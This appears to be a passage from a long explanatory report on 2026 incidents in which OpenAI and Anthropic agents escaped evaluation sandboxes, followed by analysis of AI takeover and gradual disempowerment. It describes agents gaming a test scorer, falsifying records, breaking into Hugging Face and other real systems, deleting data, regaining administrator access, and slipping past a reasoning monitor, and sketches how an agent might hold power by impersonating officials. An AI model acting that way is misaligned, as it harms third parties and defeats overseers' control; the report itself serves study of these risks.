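No model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and in some of these, breaking in through the named flaw is probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

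The agents could discuss their tasks because they all installed software from the same internal server. On 12 May, an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Others found notes like this and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in the server to reach the internet.

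OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face:

| Date | What staff or monitoring software noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | Agents went on misusing the server |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network during an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
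| 5 July | The server had crashed, and agents had taken administrator control of it | Staff took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |

The repairs blocked specific routes but did not change the agents. The research model had trained during the weeks the message board existed, and its agents built a new board on 8 July, a day after testing resumed. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication. An alarm about hacking was probably also easy to dismiss during a hacking test.

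### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI let three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, study what the agents did next. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

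About 1,200 agents used the new message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Within hours, they had worked out how the test generates its flags, so they could produce them without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that introduced the test, and believed that an automatic scorer would check their records and fail any agent that got its flag in the wrong way. So they began working on ways to fool the scorer. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents whose time was almost up for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own scores.

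This project led to the attack because agents hoped Hugging Face held records of other test runs that would show how the scorer worked.

1. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' login details exposed on the internet and posted them on the board.
2. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private data. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to build on this.
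3. Later that day, agents began running their own commands on the servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.
4. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at once, and activity fell. The investigators don't know why.
5. On 13 July, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access.

About 700 agents took part. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They didn't need to do this to cheat, because OpenAI had never set up the check they were trying to get round. They could have passed with the flags they had worked out on the first evening.

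Hugging Face, which could see the agents' actions but not their reasoning, concluded that they wanted to steal the test's solutions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues, who had better evidence, found that learning about the scorer was a stronger motive, since many agents already believed that their tasks had no solution. Under either explanation, the agents were trying to cheat.

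### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported an intrusion by an autonomous AI system whose owner the company could not identify. AI software that sorts security alerts had helped detect the intrusion. When staff asked leading commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to a model they could run on their own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

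On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert about its agents. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored, and realised that the two companies might be investigating the same attack. The agents had been on the internet for 12 days by then, and Hugging Face had ended the attack a week earlier. OpenAI did not notice the attack in time to stop it, so it failed the first step of Wiener's condition for stopping a machine.

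OpenAI's staff regained control fairly quickly once they understood what was happening. Within hours they removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and closed the message board. They stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords and keys. It had also reported the attack to the police, but after OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

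### A second escape in September

OpenAI announced stronger sandboxes and monitoring on 18 August, but another agent escaped on 20 September. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent was working on an information-search task without permission to use the internet, and found an indirect way to send questions to a public chatbot.

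The OpenAI agent did far less than the agents in July. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* describes at least 20 questions, one of which asked for the capital of France. A member of staff acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped it by hand. This response is more worrying than the questions, because an agent like those in July could have done a lot in two hours. OpenAI again paused training that involved tools for its most capable models, and said it would not resume training this model.

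OpenAI's account of that weekend may be incomplete. Kahn adds that Transluce AI, an independent research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

Some other September reports concern older events. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, for example, describes how agents made more than 15,000 edits to a volunteer-run website in May and June, apparently to communicate with one another, and how nobody noticed until late August.

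### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July and found a fourth incident in August. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the environment connected to the real internet.

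| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
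| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that 15 systems installed, and used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database |

Anthropic at first thought these incidents were mostly operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In its September assessment, it called the behaviour misaligned because the models had been reckless and their reasoning biased. They kept working on the exercise even when this could cause real harm, and they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

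The strongest evidence of bias comes from experiments with Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model from points in the original run and edited what it saw. When they added signs that the systems were real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm but otherwise behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed individual results from the run to copies of Mythos 5 that had not seen the earlier work, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The model could therefore recognise the signs, but tended not to in the middle of the task.

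Opus 4.7, by contrast, understood that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it did not. The research model's decision to stop its attack may have been luck, because the model continued in most of the reruns.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no cooperation with other agents, and no goal beyond the exercise in any of the four incidents. But a model can mislead a supervisor without hiding anything. When Anthropic tested new monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning, the software missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated.

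### Power, a test score or bad security

Some people see these incidents as ordinary security failures. HCAMag's *OpenAI's AI agents went rogue, hacked a tech startup during testing* reports the view of Berkeley professor Deirdre Mulligan that OpenAI had not built an adequately secure sandbox. Anthropic also says that its four incidents would not have happened if its partner had isolated the exercises properly. The same explanation fits a case reported by OpenAI, in which one of its models attacked a real website during an outside partner's exercise because the fictional target happened to have the same name and the partner had left the internet connected.

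Bad security let the agents get out, but it does not explain why they kept going. In July, many of them recognised that attacking a real company was not part of the task. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only a handful of the 1,200 considered telling OpenAI, and none did. In another case, no barrier failed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took actions that nobody had authorised.

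The reckless pursuit of a test score explains more. AI researchers call it "reward hacking" when a model scores well without doing the task as its developers intended. OpenAI found that training had encouraged reward hacking. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no setting for the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights and changed the time directly, and the training process rewarded it. Such behaviour became more common as training continued. Agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer OpenAI let them work.

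The explanation that each agent was trying to get a high score is too simple for what happened in July, because some agents gave up their own scores to help the others. The investigators suggest that agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions, since OpenAI had trained them to work together. If so, the agents carried a useful habit into a situation where nobody wanted it.

The agents collected passwords, created administrator accounts and took over machines because this access helped them pursue a goal unrelated to power. The second and third steps of the argument predict this behaviour, and the July attack is strong evidence for both steps. There is much less evidence that the agents valued access for its own sake or tried to avoid being switched off. Some ended their own runs to help others, and the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task. Neither company reports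 an agent resisting attempts by staff to shut it down.

The best explanation therefore combines all three. Agents pursuing a score sought access as a means to it, and poor security let them get it. The agents' lack of grand ambitions is little reassurance, because Hugging Face suffered the same break-in regardless of their motive.

The evidence also has limits. There were more than a thousand very long records, too much for the investigators to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, although that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They also found that at least 7% of the agents had falsified parts of their own records. The falsifications they saw were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer rather than people, but better falsifications would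 have been harder to find.

### Would the usual safeguards have stopped them?

The models lacked the protections in the versions customers use. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in its products, and found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise other systems. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents.

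These results suggest that a similar attack by an ordinary customer's agent has become much less likely. But the companies ran the tests themselves, after they knew what to look for. A hundredfold reduction might also protect less when agents share what they find, as they did when one agent discovered the way into Hugging Face's servers and hundreds copied it.

The safeguards offer the least protection while a model is being trained and tested before release, when the risk may be greatest. Companies test a model's most dangerous abilities with the filters off, so preventing harm then depends mostly on the sandbox and the model's own restraint. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's newer models still took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

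### From a break-in to lasting control

The last step of the argument, from access to lasting control, is the hardest to support. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who worked on the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, doubts that AI could take over by force. This doubt is well founded, because getting into an institution's computers is very different from controlling the institution.

Suppose an agent gains administrator access to the system that pays a country's pensions. It could stop every payment tonight. By morning, pensioners would be complaining and the ministry's staff would be looking for the cause. They could disconnect the system, restore an old copy and ask the banks to pay last month's amounts again. To keep control of pensions, the agent would need much more than a password:

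| What it needs | Why | What the 2026 incidents show |
|---|---|---|
| Continued access | Staff can change passwords and rebuild machines | Agents got back into OpenAI's server after a repair, but OpenAI and Hugging Face later shut them out |
| Money | Computing power, services and workers cost money | Mythos 5 looked for ways to pay for a phone number, and failed |
| Physical work | Someone has to power, repair and guard the machines | Nothing, because the agents acted only through computers |
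| Legitimacy | Officials, courts and banks must accept its orders as valid | Nothing, because no agent claimed any authority over an institution |
| Human cooperation | An institution works only if its staff do their jobs | Agents organised one another, but the companies' accounts describe no attempt to organise people |

The incidents are therefore mainly evidence about access, which the agents were surprisingly good at gaining and fairly good at regaining, at least while nobody was looking for them. After OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, they found another way to the internet in only about three days. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found tools that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. But these agents were working inside OpenAI, on computers that OpenAI paid for and could turn off. To survive a shutdown, they would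 have had to move to computers elsewhere and keep paying for them.

Mythos 5's attempt to get money shows how one missing resource can delay an agent. It needed an email address to publish its package, a phone number to register the address, and money to buy the number. It tried login details for payment companies and looked for cryptocurrency, without success. It then found a free email service that did not require a phone number. The lack of money slowed it down but did not stop it, because it could get an email address for free, unlike armed guards or power stations.

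Some of the other gaps may be easier to close than they look. An agent with money would not need robots for physical work because it could hire people, as Luna did for its shop through ordinary job advertisements. It could also make up for its lack of legitimacy by sending orders in a real official's name. Staff would obey as long as they believed the orders came from that official, so such a takeover would depend on nobody finding out. The falsified records from July deserve attention for this reason, even though the agents made them only to fool a scorer.

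An agent can also do serious damage without meeting any of these conditions. Opus 4.7 deleted a company's records without money, workers or anyone's consent, and an agent that switched off a hospital's computers would not need to run the hospital afterwards. The incidents give little reason to dismiss Ball's doubts that AI could seize and keep power, but those doubts are much less reassuring to an organisation whose systems an agent can enter over a weekend.

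## The argument that people could lose control by degrees

Some researchers worry less about an AI attack than about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in many separate cases. They worry about this more because an AI agent that broke into a ministry's computers would still lack money, workers and any claim to be obeyed, while a system the ministry had bought and put to work would get all three from it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. On this argument, people could lose influence even if no AI sought power and every system did exactly what its owner asked.

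### Why institutions need people

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, though far from perfectly.
2. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. It is also because institutions need people to work, pay taxes, fight and cooperate.
3. AI may come to do most of what institutions need people for, and do it better or more cheaply.
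4. Institutions will then need people less, and people will find it harder to steer them.
5. Losses of influence in one part of society will make losses in the others harder to resist.
6. After enough of these losses, people may be unable to command resources or affect what happens, and unable to recover that ability.

The second step is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people's work. Kulveit and colleagues use the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas don't have to care about the customer to supply it. They do so mostly for their own benefit, because the customer has money, usually earned by working. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, consumer spending was about 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP had stayed around 60% for over a century. If AI did most of the work, most people would no longer get their money from wages, and companies would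 have less reason to make what those people want.

The argument depends most on its third step. Workers replaced by earlier machines found other work, which Kulveit and colleagues attribute to the narrow range of tasks those machines could do. A calculator took over arithmetic but left people to decide what to calculate. An AI system that could do both, and nearly any other mental work, could also take the new jobs created by its use. If AI stays clearly worse than people at a large share of valuable work, the argument is much weaker.

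People might become richer while they lost control. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people direct the use of 90 of them. It then grows to 1,000 units, of which people direct 200 and AI systems direct the rest. People now direct more than twice as much as before, but their share has fallen from 90% to 20%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and electricity until people struggle to afford necessities.

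People could lose control without anyone choosing that outcome. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't. The same pressure favours agents over tools. People may also stop learning skills before AI can replace them, because they expect that it soon will. A student who thinks AI will soon translate contracts has little reason to spend five years learning to do it. If enough students think so, firms will have few human translators to hire, even if the AI turns out worse than expected.

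Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture, including beliefs, customs, art and media. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can write, recommend and repeat material without that limit. The paper's example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and later models from other companies learned enough from these texts to imitate it after a few lines of prompting. But people posted the conversations and wrote the articles, so Sydney is weak evidence that a culture can continue without people. The economic and political parts of the argument are better supported.

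### Taxes and the comparison with oil states

States need money, and they get much of it by taxing work. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government could raise this way:

largest labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε describes how strongly the amount of taxable work responds to the tax. If ε is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the limit is 46% of GDP when owners of capital receive 40% of income, and below 10% when they receive 90%. In the second case, a government would have to raise most of its revenue from other taxes, probably on AI companies and their customers.

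Political scientists use the term "rentier states" for countries whose governments rely on income from oil or other resources more than on taxing their people. They theorize that a government with oil money has less need to bargain with taxpayers and can use the money to keep the army and the rich loyal. A government that relied on AI profits might become similarly indifferent to its citizens.

The comparison supports the idea that a state's sources of income affect whom it listens to, but it has several limits. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in the North Sea in 1969, and it still is, so the institutions a country has before the money arrives evidently matter a lot. Countries with oil also differ from others in their wars, neighbours and colonial histories, which makes it hard to know how much of their politics is due to oil. And losing influence need not mean becoming poor,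 since several Gulf monarchies pay for generous public services while giving citizens little say.

The comparison with oil could understate the danger, because an oil state still needs people as soldiers, police and officials, and AI might replace some of those too. But AI might also give a government less independence than oil does, because an oilfield can't leave the country, while a multinational AI company can record its profits somewhere with lower taxes. A government that relied on such companies might have to bargain with them as it once bargained with taxpayers.

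Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on the use of AI models, collected in the customer's country. The tax could replace lost revenue and give poorer countries a share. It would do less for citizens' bargaining position, because a government funded by the tax would depend on its citizens' continued use of AI rather than their work. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax soon, while they still have reason to care about the people it would help.

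Citizens also lose influence if officials can no longer tell what the public thinks. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, gives the example of an agency that invites comments on a new rule. Officials have tended to treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cares and knows something about the issue. Once anyone can use AI to produce such a letter in a minute, officials can no longer infer this from the letter, even if every letter comes from a real person and breaks no rule.

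### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Dean Ball, who doubts that AI could take over by force, considers the concentration of power a larger danger in the long run. In a 2026 post that opened OpenAI's AI Futures blog, he argues that political and military power has always depended on people's labour. A ruler needed soldiers and police to use force, officials to organise them, and taxpayers willing to fund them. Ball quotes the philosopher David Hume's remark that political leaders have "nothing to support them but" opinion. He thinks autonomous weapons, automated offices and revenue from data centres could remove rulers' need for all these people.

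Rulers depend on soldiers who can refuse orders, which limits what rulers can do but does not guarantee that they behave well. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Two years earlier, however, troops in Beijing had obeyed orders to clear Tiananmen Square by force. A ruler with armed drones that follow every order would not be limited in this way. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance could let a government find and stop the organisers of a protest before it begins.

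An army of machines would still need mechanics, programmers, fuel and factories. Automation would probably reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs, perhaps from hundreds of thousands to a few thousand, long before reducing it to zero. Those few thousand would each have more power than a soldier has now. This would transfer power from many people to a few, and AI systems might gain none.

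Governments' published policies require some human control over weapons, but the requirement can be loose. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Commitments on nuclear weapons are stricter. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said that they would keep human control over every action critical to a decision to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control that decision. These are national policies and political statements, which a later government can change more easily than a treaty.

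They also mainly address machines that act without orders. A president who alone could command a fleet of obedient drones would satisfy a requirement for human judgement, even though nobody else could refuse. To preserve what Ball describes, a law would need to require several people, at different levels, to consent to the use of force.

Leaders might also keep the final decision but have little real choice. *AI as Strategist* describes experiments in which AI models acted as strategists, and concludes that agents could trade dozens of moves a day. Even models aware of the risk could be drawn into escalation, while the leaders responsible watched a process largely outside their control. The experiments used only a few models and scenarios, so they illustrate the problem without showing how likely it is. But they suggest that requiring leaders to give the final order offers less protection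 if AI systems have already shaped the crisis and the responses to it.

### How losses could reinforce one another

Societies would probably resist this, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the remedies may move the problem to another part of society. If companies stop paying wages, for example, voters can elect a government that taxes the companies and gives everyone an income. But citizens who live on state payments have lost their economic influence over the state, while the state has gained influence over them. Similarly, if people ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI media, they give it more power over what they read.

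Companies can also use power in one area to gain it in another. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to influence laws and public attitudes. A company might replace most of its staff with AI, spend part of the savings on lobbying against limits on automation, and then automate more. Its former employees would have less money to oppose this and could no longer strike.

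This mechanism is plausible, but the opposite can also happen, because people who have just lost their jobs can still vote, and often do so angrily. The losses reinforce one another only if companies' gains in influence outweigh the political reaction they provoke. Kulveit and colleagues show that this could happen, but not that it usually would.

They suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, and faster and more representative democratic processes. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit holds companies and countries back, the more they gain by evading it. In their view, nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the whole process. A favourable reviewer, writing in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, also knows of no good solution.

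### RAND's way of measuring it

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American research institute RAND, propose a way to measure how far such a process has gone. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A decisive coalition is a set of participants who can settle a group's choice if they agree. It is minimal if it needs every one of its members to be decisive.

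Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions
- the size of the minimal coalitions
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, including how many members are people and how many are AI systems

They also identify three ways people lose power. Organisations can include fewer people in decisions, let AI systems make decisions alongside people, or give AI systems control of the agenda, as when software decides which bids to build a road reach the commission.

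A hypothetical housing association, not taken from RAND's work, shows how the routes differ. Its five board members decide by majority. Any three can settle a question, so the board has ten minimal coalitions, one for each way to pick three people from five.

Suppose the association automates some of the board's work and cuts the board to three people. Any two can now decide, which leaves three minimal coalitions. If it cuts the board to one person, that person alone forms the only minimal coalition. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), a paper on the mathematics of combining a group's beliefs, calls such a person a "dictator".

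Now suppose the board keeps its five seats but replaces people with AI systems that vote.

| AI members | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

With two AI members on the board, people still hold most of the seats, but they can decide without an AI vote only if all three of them agree. With three AI members, people can't decide anything without an AI vote, while the AI members can decide everything without a human vote if all three agree. The board has ten minimal coalitions of three members however many of its members are AI systems, so the number and size of these coalitions don't show the change.

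Counting coalitions shows who could decide, which may differ from who usually does. If the two AI members run on the same model, they may always vote together. If each of the three people independently agrees with them half the time, the AI members lose only when all three vote against them, which is one vote in eight. Two people who always voted together would have the same advantage, but copies of one model are more likely to do so.

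An AI system can control a board's agenda without changing who sits on the board. Suppose five people again hold all the seats and need to choose a builder from 20 bids. An AI system removes 17 bids, and the board votes on the other three. All ten minimal coalitions on the board are still entirely human. But if the builder the board would have preferred was equally likely to be any of the 20, there is an 85% chance that the board never saw that builder's bid.

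The change does appear if one counts the AI system as a participant. To hire a particular builder, the association now needs the AI system to list that builder's bid and three board members to vote for it. Every minimal coalition therefore consists of the AI system and three board members. The board could regain its power through a right to see all the bids, as long as somebody reads the other 17.

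In a 2026 RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three routes because people would not know about the options an AI system had left out.

### The end state, and how to stay away from it

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could be a king with absolute power, or the entire membership of a board that requires unanimity. Whether this end state is alarming therefore depends on who belongs to the coalition. Boudreaux has in mind the case in which AI systems are in control.

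He gives three reasons why people might not recover from that case:

- The AI systems would have to decide to return power, and might not.
- People might no longer have the skills to use it.
- Removing AI from a great many decision-making structures would be expensive and complicated.

The second and third reasons could apply long before the end state, for example to an office that laid off its building manager because an AI agent did the job.

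Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes matters such as elections, military force and critical infrastructure. In the housing association, for example, a rule could require at least two people to support every decision. With two AI members on the board, this would rule out the three coalitions made up of both AI members and one person. Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to track the composition of coalitions over time and assess whether they could restore human decision-making. RAND is developing "agency audits" to examine how a new AI model might affect human decisions where people use it.

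The method requires a list of the participants and the rule by which they decide. This is easy to provide for a board, harder for a ministry, and very hard for a market or public opinion. If the method counts every reviewer as a full participant, it also cannot distinguish a careful reviewer from one who approves everything. The invented board with two AI members formally has an all-human coalition, but that coalition is of little use if one of the three people always copies the AI members' votes.

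Boudreaux therefore suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system handles. But a low override rate, like that of the Polish job centres, doesn't show whether staff were checking the recommendations. RAND's metrics also measure who has power rather than whether decisions are getting better or worse, so someone who would rather have good government than a say in it may not mind if they show people losing power.

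### AI as "normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will be transformative, but expect people to stay in charge. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its largest effects to take decades, because organisations have to turn new methods into products, adopt them, and reorganise their work. They call AI a tool that people can and should keep control of, and predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling it.

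Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains why they worry less about rapid progress. AI brings benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, so companies, professions and governments have many chances to intervene. Many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A hospital, for example, still has to consider malpractice claims, professional codes and medical device regulation, however good the software becomes.

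The guide also distinguishes having access to AI from using it for serious work. An American Medical Association survey found that the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are old for this field, but grid operators and financial firms have also been slow to give AI broad autonomy.

Slow adoption is evidence against a sudden change, but it doesn't rule out a gradual one. Google took about two years to move from AI advice to AI control of its cooling, which most people would call careful. A country could make sensible decisions like this for 30 years and still end up with few people who know how its institutions work. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) argues that AI is already changing democratic government in small steps, mostly without people noticing or consenting.

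The main disagreement is over whether rules requiring human control will hold when competition favours less of it. Narayanan and Kapoor can point to medicine and aviation, where regulation and liability have restrained companies for decades despite strong commercial pressure. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that such rules exist because people had the power to demand them, and that countries will hesitate to keep them if their rivals don't. Both seem right about different cases. Hospitals compete mostly with others under the same law, while trading firms and armies may face rivals that have no such rules.

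Human restraint also depends on people being hard to persuade, because limits outside an AI system are less secure if the system can help someone persuade others to remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. The donation experiment counts against this prediction, since AI far outperformed professional canvassers, although giving away part of a small bonus is only mildly against one's interest.

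Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, emphasise reform more. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they think that institutions need serious reforms and that society needs far more resilience, the ability to absorb damage and recover. They criticise both people who treat existing institutions as fixed and people who expect superintelligence to sweep them aside. For instance, if clinical trials delay new drugs, they want researchers to ask how to speed up the trials.

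Resilience would directly help with gradual disempowerment, since an organisation that can recover from losing its AI system can also choose to remove it. Reform could help or hurt, because some of the steps that slow an institution down are pure waste, but others let a doctor, a judge or a member of the public object. A reformer who measures only speed will tend to remove both kinds.

### Legal power, and people who never had much

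Another objection is that AI systems cannot vote or own property, so voters and shareholders will keep the final say. Shareholders could replace the managers of a company that AI runs, and voters could elect a government that promises to restrict AI. These powers are real, and keeping them is a reason to resist giving AI systems legal personhood.

Legal power has limits, though, because an order takes effect only if somebody carries it out. Ball borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for protections that exist only on paper, and warns that people can lose power even while they still vote. Property can also fail to protect its owners. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and lost much of its power to entrepreneurs.

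Owners might keep control, but most people own little of the companies concerned. A society in which a few thousand shareholders directed obedient AI systems would still be under human control, but most people would have little say in how it was run. Kulveit and colleagues focus on power that passes to AI systems, and Ball on power that passes to a few people or companies. The same loss of bargaining power could lead to either.

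One can also object that most people already have little influence. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions in the United States from 1981 to 2002 and found that when a majority disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, it generally lost. If this is typical, Kulveit and colleagues overestimate how well institutions already serve people.

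Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concede that political influence was unequal before AI, but argue that AI can make it more so. They think this can happen without full automation, because AI produces text so easily that it already changes how much effort it takes to participate in politics and to oversee it. Their reply seems right but incomplete. People who usually lose political arguments can still go on strike, leave a job or refuse an order, and employers and governments have to take this into account. Replacing their work with AI would remove the influence they have left. But the objection that influence was already unequal changes what counts as success, since keeping today's institutions unchanged would also preserve today's inequality.

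### What would count as evidence

Supporters of the thesis need to say what would count against it, because it would explain nothing if every outcome confirmed it. Material comfort can't settle the question, because the thesis allows for people who are rich and powerless. Slow adoption can't settle it either, because both sides expect that in many places. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the role of AI in legal processes and security forces, among other things. A rise in these would show that AI was doing more, but not necessarily that people had lost control, so other observations would distinguish the views better.

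| What to observe | Would support the thesis | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Work and wages | Labour's share of income keeps falling, and displaced workers find no comparable work | People move into new work and keep their share |
| Review of AI decisions | Reviewers miss more planted errors each year | Reviewers keep catching them after years with a good system |
| Government revenue | States that rely more on AI income become less responsive to voters | They respond as well as comparable states |
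| Armed force | Machines replace the people who could refuse an order | Laws keep several people's consent necessary, and armies obey them |
| Reversal | Organisations that try to return work to people cannot do it | They do it when they want to, at a cost they can bear |

Some of these will be hard to interpret. Labour's share of income can fall for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, such as weaker unions or higher rents. A government may stop listening to voters long before it earns anything from AI companies. A strong case would require a pattern across many countries in which people lose influence after institutions come to depend on them less.

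Evidence on whether people can reverse a deployment should come sooner. The normal-technology view implies that people can correct a bad deployment, while the gradual disempowerment thesis implies that this becomes harder as skills and alternatives disappear. Australia's government could return to manual investigations after Robodebt, but it had relied on the program for only about four years. A harder test would be whether an office could stop using AI after 15 years, when nobody on its staff remembered working without it.

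## AI companies: how much work they give to AI, and the dispute over handing it more

People could lose influence gradually without anyone planning it, but AI companies have to decide deliberately how much of their own work to give to AI. In late 2026, their leaders also argued publicly about whether people should one day hand far more over to AI systems.

Directing the development of new AI systems is itself a form of power over society, because whoever does it shapes what later systems can do and how they behave. Suppose an AI company asks an AI agent to write the automatic checks that score a new model during training. The checks give full marks for finishing a task and nothing for stopping to ask permission, so training produces a model that rarely asks. The company sells this model, and within weeks a shop, a bank and a benefits office are using it, though nobody there has seen the checks.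 If the new model then writes the checks for its successor, the successor may also rarely ask permission.

A human engineer could write the same bad checks. Control depends on whether anyone at the company reads them and knows enough to object.

### Writing the code

An AI system that chooses a company's experiments may have more power than one that writes all of the company's code to its researchers' instructions, even if the first system writes no code. The evidence is different for writing code, choosing experiments, and approving a finished model for release.

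Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports Google DeepMind figures from October showing that AI wrote most of the production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. These findings are compatible because an AI system may write every line of a change that a person requested and redirected. The other 12% or so of changes needed no such help, but a count of changes doesn't show how important they were.

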